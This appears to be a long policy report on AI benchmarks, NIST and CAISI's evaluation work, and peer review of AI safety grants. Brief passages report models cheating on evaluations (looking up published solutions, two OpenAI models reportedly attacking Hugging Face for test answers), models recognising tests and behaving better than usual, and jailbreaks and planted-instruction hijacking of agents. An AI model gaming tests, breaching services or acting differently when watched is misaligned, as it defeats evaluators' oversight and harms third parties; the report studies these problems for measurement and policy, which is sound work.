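ImageNet, the most influential AI benchmark of the past 20 years, came from Fei-Fei Li and other university researchers, not from NIST or DARPA. They collected millions of labeled photos and ran an annual contest on them from 2010 to 2017. In 2012 a neural network called AlexNet won with an error rate of about 15 percent, compared with about 26 percent for the runner-up. *Persistence Paradox in Dynamic Science* (2025) describes this result as the widely acknowledged start of the shift to deep learning, the approach behind nearly all of today's leading AI systems.

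Most experts had considered such networks impractical. Andrew Gordon Wilson, a machine learning researcher quoted in *Perspectives on the State and Future of Deep Learning* (2023), thinks that without benchmarks like ImageNet the field might have taken many more years to accept deep learning, or might not have accepted it even by 2023. This is one person's guess, but it is plausible because a large win on a test that everyone already trusts is harder for skeptics to dismiss than an unfashionable theory.

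ImageNet is therefore good evidence that shared tests can speed up AI, but not that a federal agency has to run them. People outside the federal agencies had already shown that they could run such tests. According to the textbook *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021), a graduate student, David Aha, created the UCI repository, which made many machine learning datasets easily available. *Towards transparency in NLP shared tasks* (2021) counts 67 shared tasks at just three language conferences in 2020.

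The academic organizers had learned from the government programs, though. *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (2025) argues that DARPA had the authority and money to make the common task method normal in AI research, and that this laid the groundwork for modern benchmarks. A government can also use data that others can't easily get, such as the large numbers of police photos that NIST's face tests rely on.

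### Overfitting to benchmarks

A system overfits when it learns the peculiarities of particular examples instead of a skill that works on new ones. A research field can overfit too. Suppose 100 groups have equally good systems that would each answer 80 percent of all possible questions correctly. On a test of 1,000 questions, chance moves each score up or down by about 1.3 percentage points. If the groups' errors are independent, the luckiest group will score about 83 percent. Others may then copy its method, although it is no better than theirs. On a new test, the winner would probably fall back to about 80 percent.

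Hidden tests and new questions every year limit this problem, and NIST's speech tests usually had both. MNIST and ImageNet were more exposed to it because researchers used the same test images for years.

Reusing the same public tests seems to have done less damage than one might expect. In 2019 Chhavi Yadav and Léon Bottou reconstructed 50,000 test digits that MNIST's creators had never distributed. Programs made slightly more errors on them, but the ranking of methods stayed much the same. That year Benjamin Recht and colleagues also built a new ImageNet test by following the original procedure. Accuracy fell by 11 to 14 percentage points, but the systems that did better on the old test also did better on the new one. The new photos were apparently somewhat harder, and the old test had still helped researchers find better methods.

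Other benchmarks have been less reliable. *Position* (2026) cites research showing that which method wins often depends more on the choice of test set than on the method itself, and that small random differences in training can change scores by more than the reported gains.

### Narrow targets

A system can also do well on new examples of the same kind but fail at what people want it to do. Aksënova, van Esch and colleagues, most of them at Google, noted in *How Might We Create Better Benchmarks for Speech Recognition?* (2021) that some speech systems with impressive benchmark scores struggled in other settings.

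*Connecting the Dots*, by Metzger, Srivastava and colleagues, tested how well 16 speech systems released between 2021 and 2025 handled different accents. Many had error rates close to zero on mainstream American English. But in each dataset, the average error rate was 9 to 26 percentage points higher for the worst-handled accent than for the standard one. This gap shrank significantly over time in only two of the datasets, and in one of those it had begun to grow again.

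The systems' developers had reported 61 benchmark evaluations of their own, only 12 of which considered a range of accents. A developer who doesn't measure a weakness may not notice when a new version makes it worse. Several of the older speech collections came from Defense Department programs, and Metzger and colleagues criticize the field for valuing the quantity of speech over the variety of speakers. A public agency could correct this by adding neglected accents to its tests, much as NIST reported face recognition results by race.

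Shared tests may also narrow the range of ideas researchers try. *Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?* (2025) summarizes Bernard Koch and David Peterson's argument that benchmarks helped create a scientific monoculture. If researchers must beat the top score to publish in the best places, making small improvements to a proven method is safer than inventing a new one. Koch and Peterson partly blame benchmarks for the rapid decline of several rivals to deep learning after about 2014, because deep learning systems can reliably raise their scores by getting bigger.

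The history of deep learning partly supports critics of public test programs. Researchers had worked on neural networks for decades before AlexNet, and a funder who judged every approach by its latest score might have dropped them in the 1990s. These tests are good at showing which methods work now, so a funder who relies on them also needs to keep some money for methods that currently score poorly.

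## NIST's measurement work on today's AI models

Most of the older test programs scored systems against an agreed right answer, such as the words a speaker had said. Developers and buyers now ask harder questions about general-purpose models, such as whether one can break into a company's network or give sound medical advice. NIST and its AI center, CAISI, have published useful methods for measuring such abilities, and AI companies have fixed security flaws that CAISI found. There is much less evidence that the work has made research cheaper or changed what anyone buys.

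### Turning a question into a test

A tester starts by turning a vague question into one they can answer by counting. "Is this model good at customer service?" might become "What share of refund requests does it settle correctly under the company's policy?" The narrower question leaves out politeness and speed, so a high score would not show that the model is polite or fast.

Next, the tester has to choose the requests. Suppose a model correctly settles 95 percent of simple requests but only 50 percent of awkward ones, such as those with a missing receipt. If a fifth of real requests are awkward, the model will get 86 percent right at work (0.8 × 95 + 0.2 × 50). It would score 95 percent on a test of only simple requests, and adding a thousand more of them would only make the wrong estimate more precise. Drawing the test at random from real requests avoids this problem, if the company keeps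 records and can share them.

By March 2026 NIST had drafted voluntary guidance on automated benchmark tests of language models. Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) outlines the guidance's three stages: set the objective and select a benchmark, run the test, then analyze and report the results. The Princeton researchers also sent NIST their findings on the reliability of AI agents, which carry out tasks with many steps. An average score can hide reliability problems. An agent that completes 80 percent of its tasks might always fail the same fifth of them, or it might fail at random on any task one time in five. A company can avoid giving the first kind of agent the tasks it fails, but it would have to check all of the second kind's work.

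### A gap of three points

Suppose two models answer the same 200 questions. Model A gets 164 right, or 82 percent, and model B gets 158 right, or 79 percent. Their standard errors are:

- Model A: √(0.82 × 0.18 / 200) = 2.7 percentage points
- Model B: √(0.79 × 0.21 / 200) = 2.9 percentage points

If the models had answered separate sets of questions, the standard error of the gap between their scores would be √(2.7² + 2.9²), or about 4 points. The 95 percent confidence interval would run from about −5 to 11 points. That range includes zero, so model B might be as good as model A, or better.

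Because both models answered the same questions, the tester can learn more by looking only at the questions on which they differed. Suppose A alone was right on 18 questions and B alone on 12. If the models were equally good, each of these 30 questions would be like a coin toss. Thirty tosses produce a split at least as uneven as 18 to 12 more than a third of the time, so the gap could easily be luck.

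But the same two scores could arise if A alone was right on six questions and B alone was right on none. Equally good models would produce a split that lopsided only about 3 percent of the time (2 × 0.5⁶), so A is probably better. A reader who sees only "82 percent" and "79 percent" can't tell which case occurred.

More questions would help. If the models answered separate sets of questions, each would need about 1,340 for a three-point gap to pass the usual 95 percent threshold. If they answered the same questions and differed on 15 percent of them, about 640 would be enough. A developer who skips this calculation may adopt an expensive training method because of a gain that was due only to chance. Better statistics could therefore save research money, though nobody seems to have measured how much.

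Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, the full report behind NIST's comparison of 22 models, use methods that take account of how hard each question is. A simple model of this type is:

log(p / (1 − p)) = a − d

Here p is the chance that a model answers a question correctly, a is the model's ability and d is the question's difficulty. A model with an ability of 1.5 has an 82 percent chance on a question of difficulty 0 and a 38 percent chance on one of difficulty 2. The analyst estimates the abilities and difficulties together from all the models' answers.

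This lets a tester separate uncertainty caused by the choice of questions from uncertainty caused by a model's inconsistent answers. If most of it comes from the questions, the tester should write new ones rather than waste money rerunning the same test. The difficulty estimates can also expose bad questions. If weak models get a question right and strong models get it wrong, the answer key may be mistaken. According to Future Ethics' *We Don't Measure AI As Well As We Think We Do*, the data came from three well-known tests covering graduate-level science, hard reasoning problems and questions in many languages.

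### Results outside the test

A model can do well on a test and still disappoint in use, because users leave out facts, phrase questions badly and ignore good advice. NIST (2024) started ARIA (Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI), a program to study this gap. It combines ordinary model tests with field tests and red-teaming, in which people try to make a system misbehave. After a pilot, NIST was still working out how to account for measurement uncertainty in ARIA's combined scores. Without knowing that uncertainty, a buyer can't tell which differences between systems are real. In August 2026 NIST announced a broader framework, the TEVV-Athlon, that organizations can adapt to assess the real-world effects of their own systems.

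When testing for dangerous abilities, testers often want to know a model's uplift, or how much it adds to what a person could already do. They might give 100 novices a laboratory task with the model's help and another 100 the same task with only the internet. If 30 succeed with the model and 20 without it, the estimated uplift is 10 percentage points, but the 95 percent confidence interval runs from about −2 to 22 points, so even a study of 200 people could fail to show whether the model helped.

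NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026) invites comments on draft guidance for this kind of test until February 22, 2027. "SI" stands for "super intelligence", the name for AI that President Trump introduced by executive order, according to Dinner's *We are getting a lot of pressure from the administrator himself* (2026).

### Models that cheat or recognize a test

A model can also get a high score by cheating, for example by looking up the answers. CAISI researchers wrote in December 2025 that models taking hacking tests had found published solutions online. The two OpenAI models that attacked Hugging Face in July 2026 to get test answers were a more extreme case. Testers can catch some cheating by reading the log of a model's actions, and prevent some by cutting off its internet access.

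NIST's blind-testing program keeps its questions secret so that they don't leak into training data. It begins with quantum science, genomics and public safety, according to *NIST Launches New Testbed Program to Evaluate AI Model Performance* (Bennet, 2026). Developers can submit models for testing. PYMNTS reports that researchers can also contribute their own data, and that NIST then tests leading models on it and sends them the comparison. A genomics laboratory could then choose a model without running all the tests itself. This is one of the more direct ways NIST could make research cheaper, but the program is too new to show whether it will.

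A model may also detect that it is being tested and behave better than usual. Secret questions don't solve this, because an unfamiliar question can still look like a test. Testers can make tasks more realistic, compare a model's behavior in tests with its behavior in ordinary use, and search its written reasoning for mentions of tests. They still can't rule the problem out, because a model might detect a test without writing anything about it.

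### The AI Risk Management Framework and agent standards

In January 2023 NIST published its AI Risk Management Framework, which divides the work into four functions: govern, map, measure and manage. A hospital that buys software to flag urgent X-rays would put someone in charge of it (govern), work out who could be hurt and how (map), test how often it misses an urgent case (measure), and decide what to do about the misses (manage). The framework doesn't score any system, so the hospital chooses the test and decides how many misses are too many. In July 2024 NIST added a guide for generative AI that covers 12 risks, including false answers and help with making weapons.

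A company could cite the framework and describe its existing procedures in NIST's terms without changing any of them. A 2025 Texas AI law gave companies a stronger reason to follow NIST's guidance. Under the law, a company that discovers a violation through its own internal review can defend itself by showing that it substantially complies with NIST's generative AI guide or another recognized framework. This legal protection may not lead to better products or cheaper research.

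In early 2026, CAISI also asked the public how to secure AI agents and started an initiative on standards for them. One aim of the initiative is to help agents and services from different companies work together, which could save each company from writing its own connections. This could plausibly help innovation, but standards usually take years to agree on, and it is too early to say whether companies will adopt these.

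### Three names and a small staff

The Biden administration created the AI Safety Institute at NIST in late 2023. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick turned it into CAISI in June 2025, and the department's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* described the new center as "Pro-Innovation, Pro-Science". Lutnick directed it to focus on demonstrable risks, such as cyberattacks and biological weapons, and to assess foreign models. Two people familiar with CAISI told Transformer, for *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*, that it was still testing and studying the most capable models, as it had under Biden. By October 2026 it had a third name, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), though most of its publications carry the name CAISI.

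The center has had trouble keeping a leader. In April 2026 the White House removed Collin Burns, a former Anthropic researcher, as director after four days. The next director, Chris Fall, resigned in July after three months, and NIST's director, Arvind Raman, took over as acting head, according to Bennet's *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director* (2026). In October the administration was planning to have three senior CAISI officials report to the White House, according to a news report summarized in Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026). A White House official attributed the plan to coordination problems with the Commerce Department.

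Some critics fear the White House could soften or suppress findings to please the AI industry, as ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026) reports. Others think that being closer to the president could bring CAISI more attention and money.

CAISI is small compared with its British counterpart, the AI Security Institute. Transformer reports that the British institute has more than three times CAISI's staff and almost six times its funding, while ABC News puts its funding at about eight times CAISI's. The figures differ mainly because Transformer counts $15 million for CAISI, including part of a loan from a federal technology fund, and ABC News counts only the $10 million from Congress. Both imply a British budget of roughly $80 million to $90 million.

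### Evaluations of Chinese models

CAISI's best-known evaluations compare Chinese models with American ones. In September 2025, CAISI published tests of three models from the Chinese company DeepSeek. When testers used a common jailbreak, DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94 percent of openly malicious requests, compared with 8 percent for the American models. Agents built on that DeepSeek model were, on average, 12 times as likely as agents built on the American models to follow malicious instructions that an attacker had planted in their task.

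In April 2026 CAISI tested DeepSeek V4 Pro, whose weights (the numbers that determine how it behaves) anyone can download. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro* puts it about eight months behind the best American models. CAISI found that V4 Pro performed about as well as OpenAI's GPT-5 on nine benchmarks in five areas, according to Digital Today. The eight months is the time between GPT-5's release in August 2025 and V4 Pro's in April 2026.

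The lag is easier to understand than an average score, but it depends on the choice of benchmarks. A model might be two months behind in mathematics and a year behind in hacking, so a different mix of tests would produce a different lag. The administration's interest in selling American AI is another reason for caution, but anyone with enough computing power can download V4 Pro and repeat the public parts of the test.

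Senator Ted Budd, a North Carolina Republican, argues that CAISI's DeepSeek findings help businesses avoid unsafe Chinese models (Senator Budd's office, 2026). The argument is reasonable, since a company choosing a model for an agent should care about a twelvefold difference in how easily attackers can hijack it. But Budd's letter gives no example of a business that changed its choice of model. Many companies already had other reasons to avoid Chinese models, so CAISI may not have changed many decisions.

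### A chemistry test built with Scale AI

In October 2026 Scale AI, a company that builds tests and training data for AI, released a chemistry benchmark called DualChem, which it had developed with CAISI. Its 600 questions, which Scale kept secret, cover subjects such as designing molecules and making compounds. Experts wrote questions whose answers could be used for good or harm, because earlier benchmarks had concentrated on openly harmful requests.

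Scale ran about 30 leading models on the benchmark. They typically answered about 50 percent of the questions correctly, and the best reached about 67 percent, according to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026). With 600 questions, the standard error of each score is about 2 points, so the 17-point gap is far too large to be due to chance.

Scale also looked at when models refused to answer. A well-designed model would refuse more often when a question carried high risk and little benefit, but Scale did not find that pattern. Models usually answered even the questions they identified as potentially dangerous. Developers could use this result to improve their safeguards, and perhaps also to keep their models from refusing harmless questions from chemists.

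The researchers wanted to learn how much a model helps a novice, but DualChem doesn't test this directly. A novice might misunderstand a correct answer or lack the equipment to use it. A trial with people would be a better test, though much slower and more expensive.

CAISI and Scale did the work under a cooperative research agreement, which allows a federal laboratory to contribute staff and facilities but not to pay its partner. Scale says that it contributed the capacity to build tests, and that the government contributed expertise on risks and chose chemistry as the topic. The arrangement could be an efficient use of a small public budget, because a private company did much of the work. But Scale makes money from such tests and might have built a similar one without the agreement.

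### Unpublished results

In June 2026 the administration stopped CAISI from publishing its assessments of models, according to Transformer. A few days earlier, on June 2, President Trump had ordered the Treasury Department and two security agencies to develop a classified process for testing models' hacking abilities. The order lets the director of the National Security Agency decide when to share the results with developers and researchers.

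Publication hasn't stopped completely. NIST lists a CAISI assessment of GLM-5.2, a Chinese model released on June 16, a week after the first news reports of the halt. It also still publishes guidance on methods, such as the November draft on uplift.

Keeping some results secret makes sense, since a report that explains how to get past a model's safeguards could help criminals. Without the secret results, developers can still learn from NIST's general guidance, but buyers don't get its comparisons of particular models. Budd, who supports the administration's security aims, asked it to let CAISI publish where possible because open findings help other researchers.

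The halt also undermines NIST's own target for CAISI, which is a number of published evaluation reports.

The rules for testing are also secret, and a start-up that hasn't seen them can't prepare for the tests. The White House finalized a voluntary framework for testing advanced models in August but had not released it when CBS News published *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026). It later declined to give key documents to a nonprofit that had sued for them, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*.

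### Decisions that changed

Developers provide the clearest evidence that anyone acts on CAISI's findings. In September 2025, OpenAI wrote that CAISI had found two previously unknown security flaws in ChatGPT Agent, which operates a computer for its user. An attacker could have combined the flaws to take control of the computer the agent was using and impersonate the user on other websites. CAISI's attack worked about half the time. OpenAI fixed the flaws within one business day.

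In the same month, Anthropic wrote that it had restructured some of its safeguards after tests by CAISI and the British institute. Both companies have reasons to stay on good terms with the government, so they may have exaggerated CAISI's importance. But OpenAI's account is specific, and the company's own tests had evidently missed the flaws. Private security researchers or criminals might have found them later.

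These fixes made products safer and may have spared the companies an expensive breach, but they are not evidence of cheaper research or higher sales.

More recent documents contain less evidence of CAISI's influence. Developers describe a new model's abilities and risks in a system card. Transformer found that the cards for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 and for Anthropic's Mythos and Fable listed several weaknesses found by the British institute and none found by CAISI. CAISI may have reported weaknesses privately, but the comparison suggests that the larger British institute was contributing more to the safety of American products.

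CAISI also appears to have had little influence on the administration's decision to impose export controls on Mythos and Fable. It had apparently tested the model only days earlier. Transformer reports that White House advisers, cabinet members and business leaders had much more say. Transformer's main funder, Coefficient Giving, also funds AI safety work, so the publication may favor a stronger CAISI. However, its account names many of the officials involved.

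Federal purchasing may become a more regular use of CAISI's evaluations. CAISI has agreed to help the General Services Administration (GSA), which buys for much of the government, evaluate models for USAi, a platform that gives agencies access to AI tools. The agreement shows only that GSA intends to consult CAISI. If a purchasing office rejected a model because of its test results, that would be good evidence that the evaluations affect purchases.

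### Too few testers and no right of access

CAISI can't keep up with the whole industry. NIST plans fewer than ten evaluation reports for 2027, while Scale tested about 30 models on DualChem alone. Reports also become outdated quickly. By the time a company has read about V4 Pro and negotiated a contract, DeepSeek or a rival may have released a better model. The statistical methods should last longer, since a standard error is calculated the same way for new and old models. This is a reason for a small agency to spend more time on methods than on rankings.

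CAISI also has no right to test an unreleased model, since NIST describes developers' participation as voluntary. In May 2026 the Commerce Department removed, without explanation, a web page about CAISI's testing agreements with xAI, Google and Microsoft. CAISI can test open-weight models without permission, which may be one reason its most detailed public findings are about Chinese companies.

Private evaluators do similar work, and some are faster or have more staff, but they often depend on the companies they assess. The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) argues that safety claims rely entirely on tests by developers or by outsiders the developers choose. This is overstated, since CAISI and the British institute also test models, but the conflict of interest is real. The proposed clearinghouse would accredit and fund evaluators,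 so the government could make private testing more independent without doing all the testing itself.

Supporters of CAISI usually answer its critics by asking for more money. Kratsios, the President's science adviser, told Congress in January 2026 that CAISI "can certainly benefit from more resources", FedScoop (2026) reported. Representative Obernolte thinks it needs close to $100 million a year, according to FedScoop's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation*. *Building AI Readiness in the U.S. Government*, from the conservative think tank America First Policy Institute, calls for more funding and a law to protect CAISI's mission from political turnover. OpenAI has also asked for more support for CAISI.

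### A foundation and a national laboratory

More money alone wouldn't let CAISI hire quickly or match industry pay. New PhDs at AI companies often receive twice the pay cap for most government employees, and senior researchers at least five times as much, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *A National AI Laboratory to Support the Administration's AI Agenda*.

The Institute for Progress (IFP), a think tank, proposes a nonprofit foundation to raise private money for NIST. The foundation could pay visiting experts closer to what companies offer and start joint projects without waiting for the next budget. It could also help small firms take part in writing standards. By one estimate, this costs a firm about $300,000 a year for one engineer. Congress has created similar foundations for other research agencies. IFP calculates that they raise an average of $67 in donations for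 every federal dollar, but this figure doesn't measure what the donations achieved.

AI companies would be obvious donors, and CAISI tests their products. Even if a donor never asked for a favor, competitors might distrust the results. IFP acknowledges the risk and wants Congress to require safeguards.

The Federation of American Scientists proposes a national AI laboratory instead. The Commerce Department would pay for it, but an outside organization would run it under a long-term contract, as Caltech runs the Jet Propulsion Laboratory for NASA. The laboratory could offer higher pay than the civil service, and researchers could publish work that a company might keep secret. A small version would employ dozens of people and cost a few tens of millions of dollars a year. The proposal's example for the full version is Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute, which has about 700 staff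 and a budget of about $130 million, more than ten times CAISI's.

Either organization could help with staffing, but neither would have a legal right to test companies' models. The laboratory would also depend on annual appropriations, and agencies have sometimes micromanaged such laboratories or let their missions drift. Recent laboratories of this kind have taken about 18 months to set up. If the Commerce Department announced this one in January 2027, it would probably open in mid-2028, and it would test models several generations newer than those on the market when Congress approved the money.

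## How safety research grants are reviewed, and what peer review adds

In December 2023, the new AI Safety Institute was preparing to fund outside research. Six members of the House Science Committee, three from each party, warned NIST to be careful about whom it paid to study AI safety. They wrote that findings in the field "are often self-referential" and haven't improved through criticism by outside experts. They asked NIST to award the money openly and hold recipients to the same scientific standards as other federal grantees, according to the Office of Rep. Valerie Foushee's *Science Committee Leaders Stress Importance of Diligence in NIST AI Safety Research* (2023). One of the six, Jay Obernolte, now wants to give the institute's successor, CAISI, far more money, so the letter wasn't simply an attack on AI safety research.

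The lawmakers were concerned about how NIST would choose whom to fund and how the field checked its finished papers. Studies of grant and paper review suggest that reviewers are fairly good at spotting weak work but much worse at picking the best. Peer review also doesn't automatically make a field less self-referential, because when only a few hundred people work on a subject, the reviewers are often the people whose work everyone cites.

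### The planned RAND partnership

According to a spokesperson for the committee's chair, Frank Lucas, the dispute began on November 2, 2023, when NIST staff told the committee that the agency intended to give safety grants to two outside groups, without any apparent competition or public notice. NIST did not mention the plan at a public session two weeks later or at a December briefing for congressional staff. The letter named neither group, but *Congress warns science agency over AI grant to tech-linked think tank*, citing two unnamed people, identified one as RAND, a large policy research organization.

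RAND had received more than $15 million that year from Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving) for work on AI and biosecurity. Open Philanthropy, funded mostly by Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz, was a major supporter of research on catastrophic risks from AI. RAND staff had also helped to draft President Biden's executive order on AI. Critics said there was little evidence for such risks, and that emphasizing them could help the biggest AI companies by hampering competitors or distracting regulators from existing harms. In a letter, the senior Republican on the Senate Commerce Committee (2024) demanded that RAND explain its part in the order and list its federal grants for work on AI.

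The House members had cited a RAND report on AI and biological weapons as an example of research without academic peer review. According to a later version of the story, *Congress Warns Science Agency Over AI Grant To Techlinked Think Tank* (2023), RAND's spokesperson replied that they had misrepresented the report, which had gone through RAND's normal quality checks, including peer review. Both sides could be right, because RAND arranges its own reviews, whereas a journal's reviewers are chosen by an editor who normally has a different employer from the author.

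NIST said it was exploring a competitive process and had made no decisions. Nextgov's *House lawmakers press for transparency in NIST’s new AI grant funding* describes the lawmakers' fear that NIST would pay for invalid tests or research hidden by corporate secrecy. An open competition would have let NIST show whether RAND was the best choice, though there can be good reasons to skip one, since few groups have the expertise and security clearances to study biological weapons.

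### From solicitation to award

The NSF already had an open process, and in 2023 used it to fund AI safety research with money from the same donor. That February, it published a call for proposals for its Safe Learning-Enabled Systems program. Its partners were Open Philanthropy and Good Ventures, the foundation of Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna. The program's planned budget was $20 million over two rounds, with about nine awards in each. "Foundation" projects could receive up to $800,000 over three years, and larger "synergy" projects up to $1.5 million over four.

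NSF's *Safe Learning-Enabled Systems* (2023) sets out how a proposal becomes a grant:

1. A university submits a project description of up to 15 pages. NSF staff return it without review if a required section is missing.
2. A program officer, who is a specialist in the field, chooses outside experts with no conflict of interest, usually between three and ten. They write individual reviews, meet as a panel, or do both.
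3. The program officer considers their advice and recommends an award or a rejection to the head of the division. The NSF tries to reach this point within six months.
4. A grants officer checks the finances and signs the award. Until then, a professor who hires someone for the project does so at their own risk.

Reviewers' scores are advisory, so a program officer can pass over a highly rated proposal, for example to avoid funding five projects on the same problem. The NSF funds 18 percent of proposals overall. Rejected applicants receive the reviews with the reviewers' names removed.

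Reviewers judge every NSF proposal on intellectual merit, meaning its potential to advance knowledge, and on broader impacts, meaning its potential to benefit society. Economic competitiveness counts as a broader impact, so a reviewer would consider under that criterion whether a safety project might help American industry. In a survey for the National Science Board's *National Science Foundation Merit Review For a Changing Landscape* (2025), 96 percent of respondents found the intellectual merit criterion clear, but only 53 percent found the broader impacts criterion clear.

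The NSF limited the donors' role. They could observe the review and read unattributed comments, but the NSF chose the winners, and the donors' employees couldn't take part in any proposal. The donors still had some influence, because the program reflected goals they shared with the NSF. This arrangement addresses the complaint that a donor's favored researchers might get public money without competing for it, though it wouldn't satisfy someone who thinks the whole topic is misguided.

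### What counted as proof of safety

Applicants to the program had to define safety for their system in plain English, list the conditions under which that safety would hold, and explain how they would establish it. They then had to check their claims through rigorous simulation, prototypes and work with real systems. Synergy projects had to include an experiment on a real system.

A team working on a warehouse robot might define safety as "the robot does not touch a person during a delivery". The team might assume that people walk no faster than two meters per second and that the robot's cameras are clean. It could then try to prove mathematically that the robot always has time to stop, or estimate how often the robot fails to stop in time.

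The second approach takes a lot of testing. If the true chance of a collision on each delivery is p, the chance of seeing none in n independent deliveries is (1 − p)^n. To be 95 percent confident that p is below 1 in 1,000, the team needs about 3,000 deliveries without a collision, because (0.999)^3,000 is about 0.05. For 1 in a million, it needs about 3 million. Even then, the result doesn't measure the risk in a warehouse where people run.

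The NSF also would not consider projects on defending AI systems against attackers, or projects that would make a system safer mainly by improving its ordinary accuracy. The second exclusion makes sense for a safety program, because companies already pay for accuracy. But it ruled out the proposals that would most obviously improve products. If the program speeds up innovation, it will probably do so through methods that let companies use AI where the consequences of failure are now too serious.

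### The first 11 projects

In the first round, the NSF funded 11 projects for $10.9 million. Most concerned robots, vehicles and other machines that act in the physical world. The University of Virginia planned to generate rare but realistic traffic situations, find the ones that made self-driving software fail, and use them to improve the software. Princeton planned to build a supervisor that watches a robot and intervenes when necessary. Virginia Tech and Berkeley planned to stress-test AI for power systems.

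Only two of the 11 descriptions are explicitly about generative AI. Harvard proposed mathematical guarantees for systems such as ChatGPT, and UCLA and the University of Illinois proposed ways to check and enforce limits on what such systems produce. The NSF had issued the call only three months after ChatGPT appeared, and its requirement for precise guarantees suited robots better than chatbots because a collision is much easier to define than a harmful answer.

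The NSF set a January 2024 deadline for the second round, with another $10 million planned, and has since archived the solicitation. The work is fairly easy to trace because grantees have to acknowledge the NSF and its partners in their publications. For example, Xuefeng Du, Chaowei Xiao and Sharon Li credited the Wisconsin project's grant in a 2024 paper on HaloScope, a method for detecting false statements by language models without a large set of human-labeled examples. They also acknowledged other funders, including the research offices of the Air Force and Navy, so the program was not the work's only source of support.

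A list of papers would show that the grants produced research, but not whether the researchers would have done it anyway with other money. A better test would compare the winners with applicants who narrowly missed out. The program is small for such a comparison, with perhaps 20 winners in all, and the NSF doesn't publish the names of those it rejects. The final reports from the three-year projects should start to appear around the end of 2026.

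### How much of the NSF's AI money goes to safety

The NSF also funds safety research outside its dedicated programs, since professors can propose such work in general AI competitions. The Federation of American Scientists tried to measure the total in *Trust Issues*. It searched for AI-related awards from the NSF's computer science directorate in fiscal years 2018 to 2022 and found about 1,000 a year. It drew 100 at random from each year, removed those that weren't really about AI, and sorted the rest by reading their titles and abstracts.

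| Main purpose of the grant | Approximate share of AI funding, 2018–2022 |
|---|---|
| Robustness and safety | 6 percent |
| Interpretability | 2 percent |
| Fairness | 2 percent |
| Privacy | Below 1 percent in 2018, about 5 or 6 percent in 2022 |
| All four together | 10 to 15 percent |

Including grants that had one of these as a secondary aim raised the total to about 18 percent. Of the four, only privacy showed a clear trend, although officials had talked more and more about trustworthy AI.

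The NSF was spending nearly $800 million a year on AI research. If the shares applied to all of it, about $48 million a year went to robustness and $16 million to interpretability. These annual sums are much larger than the $20 million total for the NSF in the hand-built database of AI safety grants, but the two counts measure different things. The Federation would count a project to help a camera recognize road signs in fog as robustness research, but many people in AI safety wouldn't consider it part of their field.

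The Federation of American Scientists warns that the estimates are rough. If 60 of the 100 awards in one year's sample were about AI, a 6 percent share would be about four grants, with a standard error of √(0.06 × 0.94 / 60), or 3 percentage points. Pooling all five years would reduce the error to about 1.4 points. Grants also vary in size, which adds uncertainty, and an abstract may omit part of a project or overemphasize fashionable topics. The data end just before ChatGPT set off the boom in language models, so the present share could be quite different.

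### How well reviewers predict good research

The largest study of whether reviewers fund the right projects comes from medicine. In 2015 the economists Danielle Li and Leila Agha compared the review scores of more than 130,000 grants funded by the National Institutes of Health (NIH) between 1980 and 2008 with what the projects later produced. A score one standard deviation worse was associated with 7 percent fewer publications, 15 percent fewer citations and 14 percent fewer patents that built on the work. These are differences between researchers with similar publication records, grant histories and institutions, so the reviewers weren't simply rewarding famous names.

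The patent result matters most here because it links review scores to an outcome closer to commercial use. But Li and Agha could study only funded projects, because nobody can observe what a rejected project would have produced. Citations and patents are also imperfect measures of value, and a good score may have helped a researcher win other support.

Ferric Fang, Anthony Bowen and Arturo Casadevall reanalyzed the data in 2016, keeping only the roughly 103,000 grants that had scored in the top 20 percent, since the NIH now rejects most applications that score lower. Within that group, scores poorly predicted which projects would be productive. This doesn't contradict the original finding, because reviewers may be able to tell strong applications from weak ones without being able to rank the strongest.

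Reviewers also disagree with one another. In a 2018 experiment, Elizabeth Pier and colleagues had 43 reviewers assess 25 NIH applications, and scores for the same application were no closer than scores for different applications. All 25 had eventually won funding, so the experiment left out the bad proposals on which reviewers would be most likely to agree. Stephen Cole, Jonathan Cole and Gary Simon sent 150 NSF proposals to a second set of reviewers and reported in 1981 that about a quarter of the funding decisions would have changed.

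If reviewers can find the good proposals but not rank them, a funder could reject the weak ones and draw lots among the rest. The British Academy has done this for some small grants. A lottery would cost little to run and be hard to manipulate, though in a small field a program officer might do better by choosing projects that complement one another.

### Two committees and the same papers

AI researchers have run some of the best experiments on the review of finished papers. In 2014 the organizers of NeurIPS, the leading machine learning conference, had two separate committees judge the same 166 submissions. The committees disagreed on 43 of them, or 26 percent. Overall agreement was easy because both committees rejected most papers, but each rejected about half of the papers the other accepted.

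Two committees that each accepted a quarter of the papers at random would disagree on 37.5 percent (2 × 0.25 × 0.75), and each would reject three-quarters of the other's choices. The real committees did better, but not by a huge margin. The organizers repeated the experiment in 2021 with 882 papers and got a similar result; the committees disagreed on 23 percent.

Corinna Cortes and Neil Lawrence, who ran the first experiment, later checked how often other researchers had cited the papers. Reviewers' scores had no correlation with citations among accepted papers, but higher scores went with more citations among rejected papers that came out elsewhere. Cortes and Lawrence concluded that the process had been good at identifying poor papers but bad at identifying good ones.

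Reviewers also miss errors. In a 2008 British study by Sara Schroter and colleagues, reviewers for a medical journal read a paper with nine major mistakes that the researchers had inserted. On average, reviewers found between two and three. If each reviewer had an independent 29 percent chance of catching any given error, three reviewers would catch about 64 percent of errors (1 − 0.71³). In practice they probably catch fewer, because some errors are hard for everyone to see.

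Peer review could still help innovation by saving companies from trying methods that don't work. Suppose testing a published safety method costs a company $1 million and 4 in 10 methods work. Companies would then spend an average of $2.5 million to find each working method. If review raised the proportion to 5 in 10, the average would fall to $2 million. These numbers are invented, and nobody seems to have measured the real effect for AI safety research. Companies can also run the code themselves, which is often a better check than a reviewer's opinion.

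### Slow reviews and fast models

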